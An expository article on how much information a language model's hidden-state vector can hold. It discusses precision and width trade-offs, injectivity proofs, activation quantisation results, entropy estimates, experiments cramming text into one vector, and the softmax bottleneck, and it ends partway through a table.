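The number of states depends only on the product db. A vector with 384 coordinates of 8 bits has as many states as one with 768 coordinates of 4 bits. This trade-off between width and precision also affects which tokens a model can select.

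Suppose the vector has to record n yes-or-no facts, and any combination of answers is possible. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2^n of them. Each combination needs its own state, so n can be at most db. With one bit per coordinate, the 10²³¹ states are enough for 768 facts, and with four bits the 10⁹²⁵ states are enough for 3,072.

A vector needs a million bits to record every possible combination of a million features. At 16 bits per coordinate, that is a width of 62,500, nearly four times the width of Llama 3 405B.

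### Fifty features out of a million

Features in real text are mostly absent, which makes them far cheaper to record. If exactly k of m features are active, the vector only has to identify which k they are. For 50 out of a million, this takes

$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{50} \approx 782 \text{ bits}$$

With one bit per coordinate, a vector of width 768 is 14 bits short of the 782 needed to identify 50 active features, and has room for 48. Recording the strength of each of the 50 features on a 16-level scale adds 4 bits per feature, for a total of 982. Two bits per coordinate provide 1,536 bits, which is more than enough in both cases.

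When k is much smaller than m, the number of bits is roughly k log₂(m/k) + 1.44k. The width that basis pursuit needs grows in nearly the same way, so basis pursuit is close to optimal for a fixed number of bits per coordinate.

The saving comes from the features being rare, even if they are independent. If each of a million features is active with probability 1 in 20,000, independently of the others, then on average 50 are active and the whole list carries about 787 bits of information. The million bits would be needed only to cover combinations with hundreds of thousands of active features, which practically never occur.

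A vector can have enough bits to record which features are active without letting the next layer read them by dot product. One could number the features, write the numbers of the 50 active ones in 20 bits each, and store these 1,000 bits in 768 coordinates of two bits. But no dot product with this vector would show whether feature 7 is active. In the earlier example with random directions at a width of 4,096, dot products gave three false alarms with 50 active features, although 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits hold 84 times the 782 bits needed to specify which ones are active.

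### Prompts that must share a state

If there are more prompts than states, at least two prompts must end in the same state, by the pigeonhole principle. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^n prompts of n tokens, so identifying one takes n log₂ V bits. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which works out to 15.617 bits per token.

Specifying a 786-token prompt for GPT-2 takes 12,275 bits, which fits within the 12,288 bits of a 768-dimensional vector at 16 bits per coordinate. A 787-token prompt takes 12,291 bits. At that length there are about six times as many prompts as states, so some prompts must share a final hidden state, whatever the model's weights are. The model gives identical next-token probabilities for prompts that share a state. At GPT-2's maximum length of 1,024 tokens, there are about 10¹¹¹⁵ prompts for every state. In Llama 3 8B, which has a larger hidden-state vector, some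 prompts must share a state at a length of 3,863 tokens.

The argument doesn't show which prompts collide, and nearly all 787-token sequences are gibberish. If ordinary text contains about 4 bits of information per token, because most tokens are partly predictable, the vector has enough states to distinguish all ordinary texts of up to 3,072 tokens, three times GPT-2's maximum. Some long prompts must collide, but possibly no two texts that anyone would write do.

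### A proof that prompts do not collide

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different final hidden states with probability one. This seems to contradict the pigeonhole argument. The proof goes as follows:

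1. A transformer with smooth activation functions consists of operations such as addition, multiplication and exponentiation. Its final hidden state is therefore a real-analytic function of its weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point.
2. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
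3. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the two prompts. If their last tokens differ, different embeddings are enough. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the token that differs to the last position.
4. Training starts from random weights, which land on a set with no volume with probability zero. The number of possible prompts is finite, so this holds for all pairs of prompts together.
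5. A step of gradient descent bends and stretches the space of weights but does not flatten a region with volume into one without. The trained weights therefore avoid the collisions too.

Each step assumes that weights and hidden states are real numbers with infinitely many digits. As Shi and colleagues point out, a finite number of dimensions does not limit how many messages a vector can encode if precision is unlimited. Even one real number can encode a text of any length in its digits.

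Rounding breaks the argument at step 2. Suppose the final states of two prompts are random numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that they are exactly equal is zero, but if we round both to 16 bits, it is 1 in 65,536. With 65,537 prompts, at least two of the rounded numbers must be equal. So a transformer can be injective with exact arithmetic, but not once its final state is rounded to 16 bits per coordinate.

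Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that quantisation can create collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends their theorem to every layer and describes the proof as a continuous idealisation, since real computers store weights on a finite grid. The original claim that injectivity is guaranteed in practical training pipelines is therefore too strong for GPT-2 at 16 bits. At 32 bits per coordinate, the pigeonhole principle forces a collision only once inputs reach 1,574 tokens, which is more than GPT-2 accepts, so counting alone doesn't show whether collisions occur.

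Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions by comparing the final hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. No pair was closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among 343 billion pairs per model.

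These searches are good evidence that ordinary prompts don't collide, but weak evidence for the theorem. If hidden states had only 40 usable bits and the prompts were spread evenly over the possible states, 5 billion pairs would still contain no collision more than 99% of the time. The researchers also found no collisions in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, but the hidden states in those models kept a higher precision.

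### Nominal and usable bits

Von Strauss rounded the hidden states themselves. He ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts and rounded every coordinate to an evenly spaced grid. The spacing of the grid, or step size, was the same for a whole layer:

$$\text{step} = \frac{2R}{2^b - 1}$$

where R is the largest absolute value of any coordinate in that layer. At 8 bits, no two texts shared a state. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs did, mostly in the deeper layers. Yet 4,096 coordinates of 4 bits have about 10⁴⁹³² states, and prompts spread evenly over so many would never collide.

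Rounding moves each of a vector's d coordinates by at most half a step, so it moves the whole vector by at most √d/2 steps. Two vectors cannot collide if each moves less than half the distance between them, which holds if the step is smaller than that distance divided by √d. In von Strauss's measurements, this condition held at 8 bits and failed at 4 bits in the layers where collisions appeared.

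Outlier coordinates make the step large. In the made-up example below, ordinary coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the largest coordinate in the layer is either 4 or 20. The last column gives the entropy of an ordinary coordinate after rounding, which is the average number of bits it carries.

| Largest coordinate | Bits b | Step | Ordinary coordinates rounded to zero | Bits carried |
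|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.03 | 1% | 7.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.53 | 21% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.16 | 6% | 4.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.67 | 82% | 0.9 |

In the last row, 768 coordinates carry about 670 bits in total instead of 3,072. That is no longer enough to identify 50 active features out of a million.

Floating-point formats avoid part of this problem by spacing their values unevenly. The common 16-bit format BF16 has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Its values are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, but half a unit apart between 64 and 128. About half of its values lie between −1 and 1, and many of them are far smaller than any difference that matters. A coordinate that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 carries about 10.5 bits of information in its 16 bits, because most exponents almost never occur.

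The 4-bit format is much coarser. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a small network trained in this format, lists its magnitudes as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. With a sign, this gives 15 different numbers, since +0 and −0 are equal. NVFP4, Nvidia's version, multiplies each block of 16 values by a shared 8-bit scale, so an outlier coarsens the grid only for its own block. The block scales raise storage to 4.5 bits per coordinate, and the whole table of numbers also needs one 32-bit scale.

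Normalisation discards little information by comparison. The final RMSNorm gives the same result for a hidden state h and for 2h, so the vector's length does not affect the prediction. This loses about as many bits as one coordinate holds. LayerNorm also removes the mean, which loses about as many bits again.

Correlation between coordinates can reduce the information a vector holds by much more. If one coordinate always copies another, the two together hold only as much information as one. For two normally distributed coordinates with a correlation of 0.9, the loss is about 1.2 bits. These losses add up across hundreds of correlated coordinates, and hidden states often vary mostly in a few directions.

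Noise, such as accumulated rounding errors, makes nearby values indistinguishable. Suppose a coordinate lies between −R and R, and values must be at least δ apart for a later step to distinguish them. According to Shi and colleagues, the coordinate then has at most 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values. With R = 4 and δ = 0.5, that is 17 values, or about 4.1 bits, even if the number format stores 16 bits per coordinate.

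Later layers may also ignore differences that survive all this. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, uses a standard approximation for the effect of a small change a in a hidden state:

$$\text{change in the next-token distribution} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, a^\top F a$$

The change is measured in nats, the unit of a model's loss, and F is a d × d matrix of sensitivities. If F has the value 4 in one direction and 0.0001 in another, a step of length 0.1 changes the prediction by 0.02 nats in the first direction and by 0.0000005 in the second. Bits that record only differences along directions like the second are useless for predicting the next token.

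It is unclear how few directions matter in real models. In the middle layer of Mistral 7B, 128 of the 4,096 directions accounted for more than 99% of the sensitivity that Bell measured. But this estimate used only 200 texts and so could identify at most 200 sensitive directions, which made a high share for the top 128 almost inevitable. In GPT-2 models tested with 2,000 texts, the top 128 directions accounted for only 53% to 58%.

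Bell's other test also casts doubt on the ranking. Removing the 128 directions ranked most sensitive from Mistral's hidden states changed its predictions by only 0.06 nats, while removing all the others changed them by several nats. Even some large differences between hidden states therefore have little effect on the model's predictions, but they are not the ones we would expect from the ranking.

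### Rounding activations to 8 and 4 bits

Engineers round activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, to save memory and time. Their results give a practical estimate of how many bits a model needs. *PhaseQuant* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rescaling individual coordinates is enough to control outliers at 8 bits but not at 4.

The researchers rounded the weights, activations and stored attention vectors of Llama models to 4 bits, which reduced accuracy more in the smaller models than in the larger ones. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on six question-answering tasks. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

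| Model | Perplexity, 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits, some layers 8 | Accuracy, 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits, some layers 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 5.79 | 5.63 | 69.8% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 | 6.98 | 6.54 | 73.2% | 71.2% | 72.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.32 | 3.55 | 3.45 | 77.1% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.86 | 3.78 | 3.37 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 79.1% |

These results depend on FlatQuant, which transforms the activations before rounding to make outliers smaller. An older method, QuaRot, uses random rotations. In the vector (20, 1, −1, 0), for example, the largest coordinate forces a coarse grid on the others. A suitable rotation turns it into (10, 11, 9, 10), which has the same length but a largest coordinate of 11, so the grid step can be nearly halved. The weights can absorb the rotation, as in SliceGPT, so the output would be unchanged without rounding.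 With QuaRot and the simplest way of rounding weights, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 10.60 at 4 bits, compared with 6.98 for FlatQuant.

Rotation can't solve every problem with outliers. In the first few layers and the last one, the vector that a layer adds can be large compared with what the residual stream already contains. The large addition determines the step size, so rounding destroys smaller, older information. Rotation doesn't help because it leaves the lengths of both vectors unchanged. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept activations at 8 bits in the first three layers and the last. In Llama 3 8B, this recovered about half the loss in both perplexity and accuracy, which is good evidence that a few layers cause much of the damage.

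Another approach is to process the outliers separately. In *OSC*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that large outliers stay in the same coordinates from token to token, so one can identify these coordinates in advance. They used 4-bit weights and activations, except in one type of layer with less regular outliers, where they used 8-bit activations. Average accuracy fell by 2.19 points in Qwen3-8B and 1.12 points in Qwen3-30B.

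Accuracy at 4 bits also depends on the format. *ReQAT* (2026) rotates blocks of activations before rounding them to MXFP4, an alternative to NVFP4. It skips the rotation for NVFP4, whose finer scales already limit the effect of outliers. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that two changes to the scaling reduced MXFP4's accuracy gap to NVFP4 from 10% to less than 1%. Much of the loss at 4 bits therefore comes from how engineers place the grid rather than from the number of bits.

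The outliers may come partly from the architecture. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trained transformers without residual connections, so each layer replaces the hidden state instead of adding to it. These models performed slightly worse at full precision, but they had fewer extreme activations and their performance dropped much less from rounding. There is also the earlier evidence that the Adam training algorithm causes outliers, and both could contribute.

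None of these results shows that a model could work with a residual stream of 4-bit coordinates. Engineers usually round the inputs to large matrix multiplications and keep other parts at 16 bits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 4-bit release in which only some of the feed-forward layers use 4-bit activations, while attention, embeddings and the output layer stay in BF16. The 8-bit tests in *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) also keep normalisation, attention and the output layer in BF16. Each rounded step therefore uses a coarse copy of a more precise hidden state, which the rounding leaves unchanged.

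### How much entropy hidden states have

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many bits the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B use, rather than how many the model can do without. The model has a width of 2,048. The binary autoencoder is a small network that turns each hidden state into a list of 8,192 zeros and ones, then reconstructs the hidden state from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises both the entropy of the individual bits and correlations between them. The estimate for a set of hidden states is the sum of the entropies of all the bits.

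The researchers first tested the method on artificial vectors, each a sum of randomly chosen perpendicular directions. With r directions, each present half the time, the true entropy is r bits. The estimates were close to r for r up to 512. Without the penalties, they were clearly too high.

They then collected hidden states from 262,144 texts at the 1st, 2nd, 4th and later tokens, up to the 1,024th, and trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and position. The estimated entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens, then levelled off. In deeper layers it was higher and levelled off after more tokens. It always stayed below 700 bits, about 2% of the 32,768 bits that 2,048 coordinates hold at 16 bits each.

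Cho and colleagues interpret the plateau as a fixed bandwidth for each layer, beyond which the model discards or distorts information about the context. The result does suggest that a hidden state doesn't keep adding detail at the same rate as a text gets longer. But there are several reasons not to treat 700 bits as a capacity:

- The reconstruction is imperfect. In a related compression test, the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed hidden states was between 0.68 and 0.86. Whatever the autoencoder leaves out does not count towards the entropy.
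- A sample of 262,144 texts can directly show at most log₂ 262,144 = 18 bits of entropy. The higher estimates come from adding up the bits as if they were independent, but training removes only correlations between pairs. Any remaining dependence makes the sum too high.
- The estimate describes how hidden states vary across ordinary web text, and a vector optimised to store one particular passage may carry much more.

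The first problem makes the estimate too low and the second makes it too high, so 700 bits is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the hidden states contain.

A further experiment shows that the estimate depends on the texts as well as the model. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative, with up to eight solved examples in the prompt. Prompts with more examples were longer, but the hidden states at their last token had less entropy. Cho and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the model to remove information the task doesn't need. The prompts also all end at the same point in the same task, where the model only has to choose between two words, so the hidden states there may need to encode fewer distinctions.

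## How much text one vector can carry

A vector with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible states, but a language model may not be able to use all of them. One way to measure the usable capacity is to pick a text and search for a vector that makes the model reproduce it word for word. The length in tokens of the longest text the model reproduces is the capacity for that model and search method.

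### The cramming experiment

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran this search on 14 models with up to 8 billion parameters:

1. They froze the model, so none of its weights could change.
2. They put a vector of d random numbers at the start of the input, where a token's embedding would normally go, and the text after it.
3. They adjusted the d numbers by gradient descent, for up to 5,000 steps, to raise the probability of each token given the vector and the tokens before it.
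4. They counted the search as a success if the model's top prediction was right for at least 99% of the tokens.

Each text needs its own search, which took 10 to 20 minutes on one processor for the larger models and longer texts. The researchers tried 50 texts at each length.

The bit count from the last section gives a ceiling on the number of tokens n:

$$n \le \frac{db}{\log_2 V}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the ceiling is 65,536 bits / 16.97 bits per token, or about 3,860 tokens. It applies to a vector that must be able to encode any sequence of tokens. Some longer texts can still fit. For example, a model that has started to repeat "ha ha ha" needs no further information to continue for 10,000 tokens.

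The table shows the longest texts that passed the test. The natural texts came from old books, and the random texts were words drawn from a list of 100,000.

| Model | Width d | Ceiling at 16 bits, in tokens | Book text, in tokens | Random words, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 786 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 1,049 | 96 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 160 | 139 |
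| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 1,931 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 2,896 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 3,862 | 1,568 | 792 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the same limit of 1,568 tokens on the books as on fan fiction published after October 2024, too late to be in the training data. The models had probably seen some of the books in training, but this doesn't explain the results.

Width alone does not determine how much text one vector can carry. Six of the 14 models have a width of 2,048, and their limits for book text range from 128 tokens for OPT-1.3B to 512 for Llama 3.2 1B. Pythia-2.8B is wider than Pythia-1.4B, but its limit is only 128 tokens.

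Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single vector. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, which nearly fills its maximum input of 2,048. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that 128 vectors would let Llama 3.1 8B reproduce *The Hobbit*, which is about 120,000 tokens long, but they did not test this.

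### The last one per cent

Step 4 uses teacher forcing, which means the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even after it has made a mistake. Without teacher forcing, the model continues from its own output, so one early error can make everything after it wrong.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) found that this happens often. In two sets of runs with 1,568 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 99.7% and 99.96% under teacher forcing, but 1% and 40% in free generation. The few errors were mostly in the first two tokens, where they do the most damage.

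Their alternative starts with a vector that reproduces only the first token. They add one token at a time, starting each search from the previous vector, and stop when the search can't find a vector that reproduces every token within a fixed number of steps. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 1,438 tokens on average without errors, even in free generation. The original figure of 1,568 tokens is therefore only slightly too high for this model.

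For other models, the result depends heavily on the search method. With a larger step size, Tarasov and colleagues fit 430 to 544 tokens into Pythia-1.4B, compared with 160 in the original experiment. When they also changed the loss function and allowed five times as many steps, they reached 768. For Pythia-160M, though, their settings gave only 11 tokens, compared with 80 before. A measured capacity is a lower limit, since a better search might find a vector that stores more.

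### Why unpredictability sets the limit

Llama 3.1 8B reproduced twice as many tokens of book text as of random words, because the frozen model can already predict much of an ordinary text and the vector only has to supply the rest. For example, after "once upon a", the model needs almost no information from the vector to predict "time".

A token's surprisal, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the token without the vector's help. A token with a probability of ½ has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The sum over all tokens in a text is the text's total cross-entropy. Kuratov and colleagues define a vector's information gain as the amount by which it lowers that total.

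| Model | Longest text, books | Longest text, random words | Information gain, books | Information gain, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The lengths differ by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, but the information gains differ by less than 8%. For texts too long to fit, a given model's vector lowered the total cross-entropy by about the same amount whatever the text. If that amount is 4,800 bits, a text with a total of 4,000 bits is recovered completely, while one with 6,000 bits still has about 1,200 bits of uncertainty left. The same 4,800 bits are enough for 1,600 tokens at 3 bits per token, or 800 tokens at 6 bits per token.

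The Pythia models fit this pattern less well. Their information gain was 26% to 46% higher for random words than for books, so the limit is not exactly the same for every kind of text.

Tarasov and colleagues tested the same idea one token at a time, using progressive cramming. They counted the optimisation steps each added token took and compared that number with the token's surprisal. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models, and positive for all 50 texts in each. It did not weaken when they controlled for the token's position. This is good evidence that surprising tokens are harder to store, although much of the variation in difficulty must have other causes.

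### About one bit per coordinate

An information gain of 4,866 is 7.4% of the nominal capacity of 65,536 bits if the gain is in bits, and 10.7% if it is in nats, which are 1.44 bits each. Kuratov and colleagues define information gain in bits, but they give no unit in their tables, and machine-learning software usually computes cross-entropy in nats.

The 4,866 figure seems more likely to be in bits. Tarasov and colleagues, who compute surprisal with a base-2 logarithm, report a gain of 4,391 bits for the 1,438 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, or 3.05 bits per token. Dividing 4,866 by 1,568 tokens gives nearly the same result, 3.10.

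The earlier comparison of 1,568 tokens with a ceiling of 3,862, or 41%, overstates how full the vector is, because the ceiling assumes 17 bits per token, while the model needs only about 3 bits for a typical token of a book. The three Llama models use between 1.0 and 1.2 bits per coordinate, and the Pythia models use about half a bit or less.

Storing text this way is inefficient. The vector for Llama 3.1 8B takes up 8,192 bytes, more than the text it reproduces. Kuratov and colleagues report that a standard compression method, using the predictions of the small model Pythia-160M, shrinks book text to about a seventh of its size, which would be less than 1,000 bytes for 1,568 tokens.

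Part of the loss comes from many vectors encoding the same text. Starting from different random numbers, Kuratov and colleagues found different vectors for the same 64 tokens, and almost no pair had a cosine similarity above 0.8. These similarities overlapped heavily with those between vectors for different texts, so cosine similarity is a poor test of whether two such vectors store the same text. In all the cases they examined, points on the straight line between two vectors that reproduce the text produced errors. In a related experiment, *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets had a model produce all the tokens in a single step. They found that the vectors that reproduce a text form a connected set, so one can move between them along a curve but not always along a straight line.

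The model that decodes the vector also limits how much text can be recovered. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, briefly retrained them to repair the damage, and repeated the search. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32. The vector had 4,096 coordinates each time, so the differences must come from how well the layers could decode it or how well the search worked. More layers did not always help. SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers but only 335 with all 24.

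### Accessible sequences

The cramming experiments measure what a search can find, while *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on what any search could find. The paper calls a sequence of tokens accessible if some prompt makes the model produce exactly that sequence when it always picks the most probable token. The prompt can consist of any vectors, including ones that are not token embeddings.

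Their argument counts how many prompts the model can tell apart:

1. Suppose every coordinate of a prompt vector lies between −r and r, and the model cannot register differences smaller than ε. (Here ε is a distance, not an overlap between directions.)
2. Each coordinate then has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values, as in the last section's example of noise.
3. A prompt of p vectors has dp coordinates, so the number of distinguishable prompts is at most

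$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dp}$$

4. Each distinguishable prompt leads to one output, so this is also a limit on the number of accessible sequences.
5. There are V^n sequences of n tokens. Some of them must be inaccessible once V^n exceeds the limit, which happens when

$$n > p \times \frac{d\,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}$$

For Pythia-160M, Meyer and colleagues measured r as 63.6 and set ε to 1/1,024, the spacing of 16-bit numbers just above 1. Each coordinate then has about 130,000 distinguishable values, or 17 bits, which limits each prompt vector to about 835 tokens. The simpler formula gives a similar ceiling of 786 tokens because it differs only in counting 16 bits per coordinate instead of 17.

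Beyond the limit, each extra token divides the share of accessible sequences by V. Ten tokens past the limit, fewer than one sequence in 10⁴⁶ is accessible to Pythia-160M. The theorem therefore predicts that accuracy will collapse abruptly.

To test this, the researchers repeated the cramming experiment with one to five vectors and counted only exact matches in free generation. The success rate stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. The length at which the model reproduced half of the texts grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The table shows the ratio of the theoretical number of tokens per vector to the measured number for book text. The refined bound uses a separately measured range for each coordinate and accounts for some tokens being much easier to produce than others.

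| Model | Simple bound / measurement | Refined bound / measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 11.5 | 8.8 |

Meyer and colleagues describe the bound as tight to within a factor of less than 10, but even after refinement this is true of only five of the seven models. Testing on book text also makes the bound look tighter than it is, because the bound applies to arbitrary sequences of tokens. Random strings would be a fairer comparison, and the gap is larger for them because they could be recovered only at shorter lengths.

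On the other hand, a weak search makes the gap look larger than it is. The ratio of 14.3 for Llama 3.2 1B implies that each vector added about 138 tokens. Tarasov and colleagues got 402 tokens into one vector of the same model, with no errors in free generation. The simple bound is only about five times that number.

The sharp drop is weaker support for the theorem than it seems. The theorem predicts a collapse beyond the bound, but the measured collapse comes at a fifth to a twentieth of that length, where there are still far more distinguishable prompts than sequences, so something else must cause it. The same counting argument would predict a drop at the measured length if the model could use only about two bits per coordinate instead of 17, but that figure would come from the measurement, not the theory.

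The linear growth has a similar weakness. If each vector can supply a fixed amount of information, doubling the number of vectors should double the total stored, whatever the amount per vector is.

### Can the bound explain failures at copying?

Meyer and colleagues also claim that their analysis explains why transformers fail to copy long strings. The lay summary of *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* describes these sudden failures as predictable from a model's design.

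The bound for p vectors can't explain them, because the prompt for copying a string of n tokens has at least n vectors, and the bound for Pythia-160M allows about 835 tokens per vector. There are also enough prompts, since every string to be copied has its own.

The explanation therefore has to come from a second theorem, which limits the number of accessible sequences for prompts of any length. It treats a prompt as a mixture of vectors and assumes that a model cannot distinguish two mixtures that are close enough together. Some sequences must then be inaccessible when

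$$n > c\left(1 + \frac{4r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

where c is a small factor, about 1.2 for Pythia-160M in the simplest case. The threshold is exponential in the width, so the number of accessible sequences that the theorem allows is doubly exponential.

With the measured values for Pythia-160M, 4r/ε is about 260,000, and d is 768. The threshold is more than 10⁴¹⁵⁹ tokens, while the model accepts at most 2,048.

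In the copying experiment, the researchers trained models on random strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy was near 100% for short strings and fell abruptly beyond a length that differed between models. The researchers take this drop as a sign that every transformer has a limit on accessible sequences, but the limit their assumptions imply is thousands of orders of magnitude too high to explain these failures. They leave testing the second theorem to future work.

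Cramming also provides direct evidence against the explanation. A string is accessible if some prompt can make the model produce it. Pythia-1.4B reproduced 139 tokens of random text from a single vector, so strings well beyond a training length of 50 can be accessible to a model of this kind.

A more likely cause is that the models learned a way of copying that works only for lengths like those in training. Meyer and colleagues cite two earlier results that support this. Jelassi and colleagues found that even transformers trained to copy struggle as strings get longer, and Huang and colleagues proved, under idealised assumptions, that some ways of encoding position make it impossible to copy arbitrary strings. Training on strings of up to 100 tokens instead of 50 would be a simple test. If the drop moved to longer strings, the training length would be at least partly responsible, because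 a limit on accessible sequences should depend much less on it.

### Text that comes back without usable meaning

Tarasov and colleagues tested whether adding a vector of a question's text to the prompt lowers a model's accuracy on that question. This is a weaker test than asking whether the model can understand the text from the vector alone. They used HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. For each question, they searched for a vector that reproduced the question text and put it in front of that text, so the model could still read the original. The table includes only vectors that reproduced the text perfectly. Guessing would get 25% of the questions right.

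| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, vector and text | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, vector and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |

These tests only required the model to rank four given answers. On MMLU, an exam-style test where it had to write its answer, accuracy fell to almost zero and the output contained no valid answers. A random vector in the same place did little harm, so the damage comes from what the search put into the vector, not just from an unfamiliar input.

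To find where the harm arises, the researchers blocked attention to the vector in some layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal HellaSwag accuracy, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. Attention to the vector was strongest in the late layers, yet blocking it in any one of them changed almost nothing. The vector therefore seems to work by changing the early layers' computation, which makes the model reproduce the text but also disrupts its normal processing.

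This is strong evidence that a vector can make the model reproduce a text perfectly without encoding its meaning in a form the model can use. The search optimises only for predicting the right next token, not for finding a vector that is useful for other tasks. On MMLU, a vector optimised to make the model recite the question might be expected to produce something other than an answer.

The three tests don't rule out that such vectors contain some meaning, because none of them measures whether the model can answer questions about a text it receives only as a vector. Mezentsev and Oseledets report that their learned vectors seem to contain traces of the context in which a text might appear, in addition to the text itself. That is a reason to investigate further, but the model can't necessarily use the traces that researchers detect.

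### Vectors found by search and states formed by reading

The model takes a crammed vector as input in place of a token embedding. In ordinary use, each input vector for Llama 3.1 8B is one of 128,256 embeddings, so it carries at most 17 bits. The search for a crammed vector can use any point in the space, including points that no text would produce.

The model also recovers the text from the vector one token at a time. To write the 500th token, for example, it uses all its layers and can attend to the vector again, along with the 499 tokens it has already written. This is much more powerful than taking dot products with a single hidden state, so the 1,568 tokens are not evidence that thousands of features can be read from one state at once.

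When a model reads text, it computes each hidden state in one pass through fixed weights, which were trained to predict what comes next. That training doesn't directly reward hidden states from which the earlier text can be recovered word for word. For Llama 3.2 1B, the autoencoder estimate from the last section stayed below 700 bits per hidden state, while cramming put about 2,100 bits into one input vector of the same model. The estimate is rough and the two methods measure different things, but one would expect the hidden state to hold less.

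Networks that compress text by reading it are a better comparison, because their output serves the same purpose as a crammed vector. According to Kuratov and colleagues, these networks can usually compress no more than about ten tokens into each vector if the text must be recovered exactly. Crammed vectors for Llama 3.1 8B can store over a hundred times as much, but finding one took thousands of optimisation steps for each text.

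## Which outputs a d-dimensional state can select

In Llama 3 8B, the 4,096 numbers of the final hidden state determine 128,256 logits, so most combinations of logits cannot occur. This limit matters much more when the model must match the probability of every possible next token than when it only has to give the right token the highest logit.

### Matching every probability

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, proved that a model with a small width can't match every set of next-token distributions:

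1. Write the logits in a table with one row per context and one column per token. Each entry is the dot product of a final hidden state with an unembedding.
2. Like the earlier table of probes and representation vectors, this one has rank at most d, because all the vectors have d coordinates.
3. To turn a row of logits into log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts the same number from each of them. This raises the rank of the table by at most one.
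4. If the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, the model must therefore get at least one context wrong, however good its layers are.

For the smallest GPT-2, the rank is at most 769, while a table with 50,257 columns could have rank up to 50,257.

A made-up case with three tokens and a width of 1 shows the problem:

| Context | hot | salty | cold | log₂ of hot/cold | log₂ of salty/cold |
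|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is too | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 1 | 0 |
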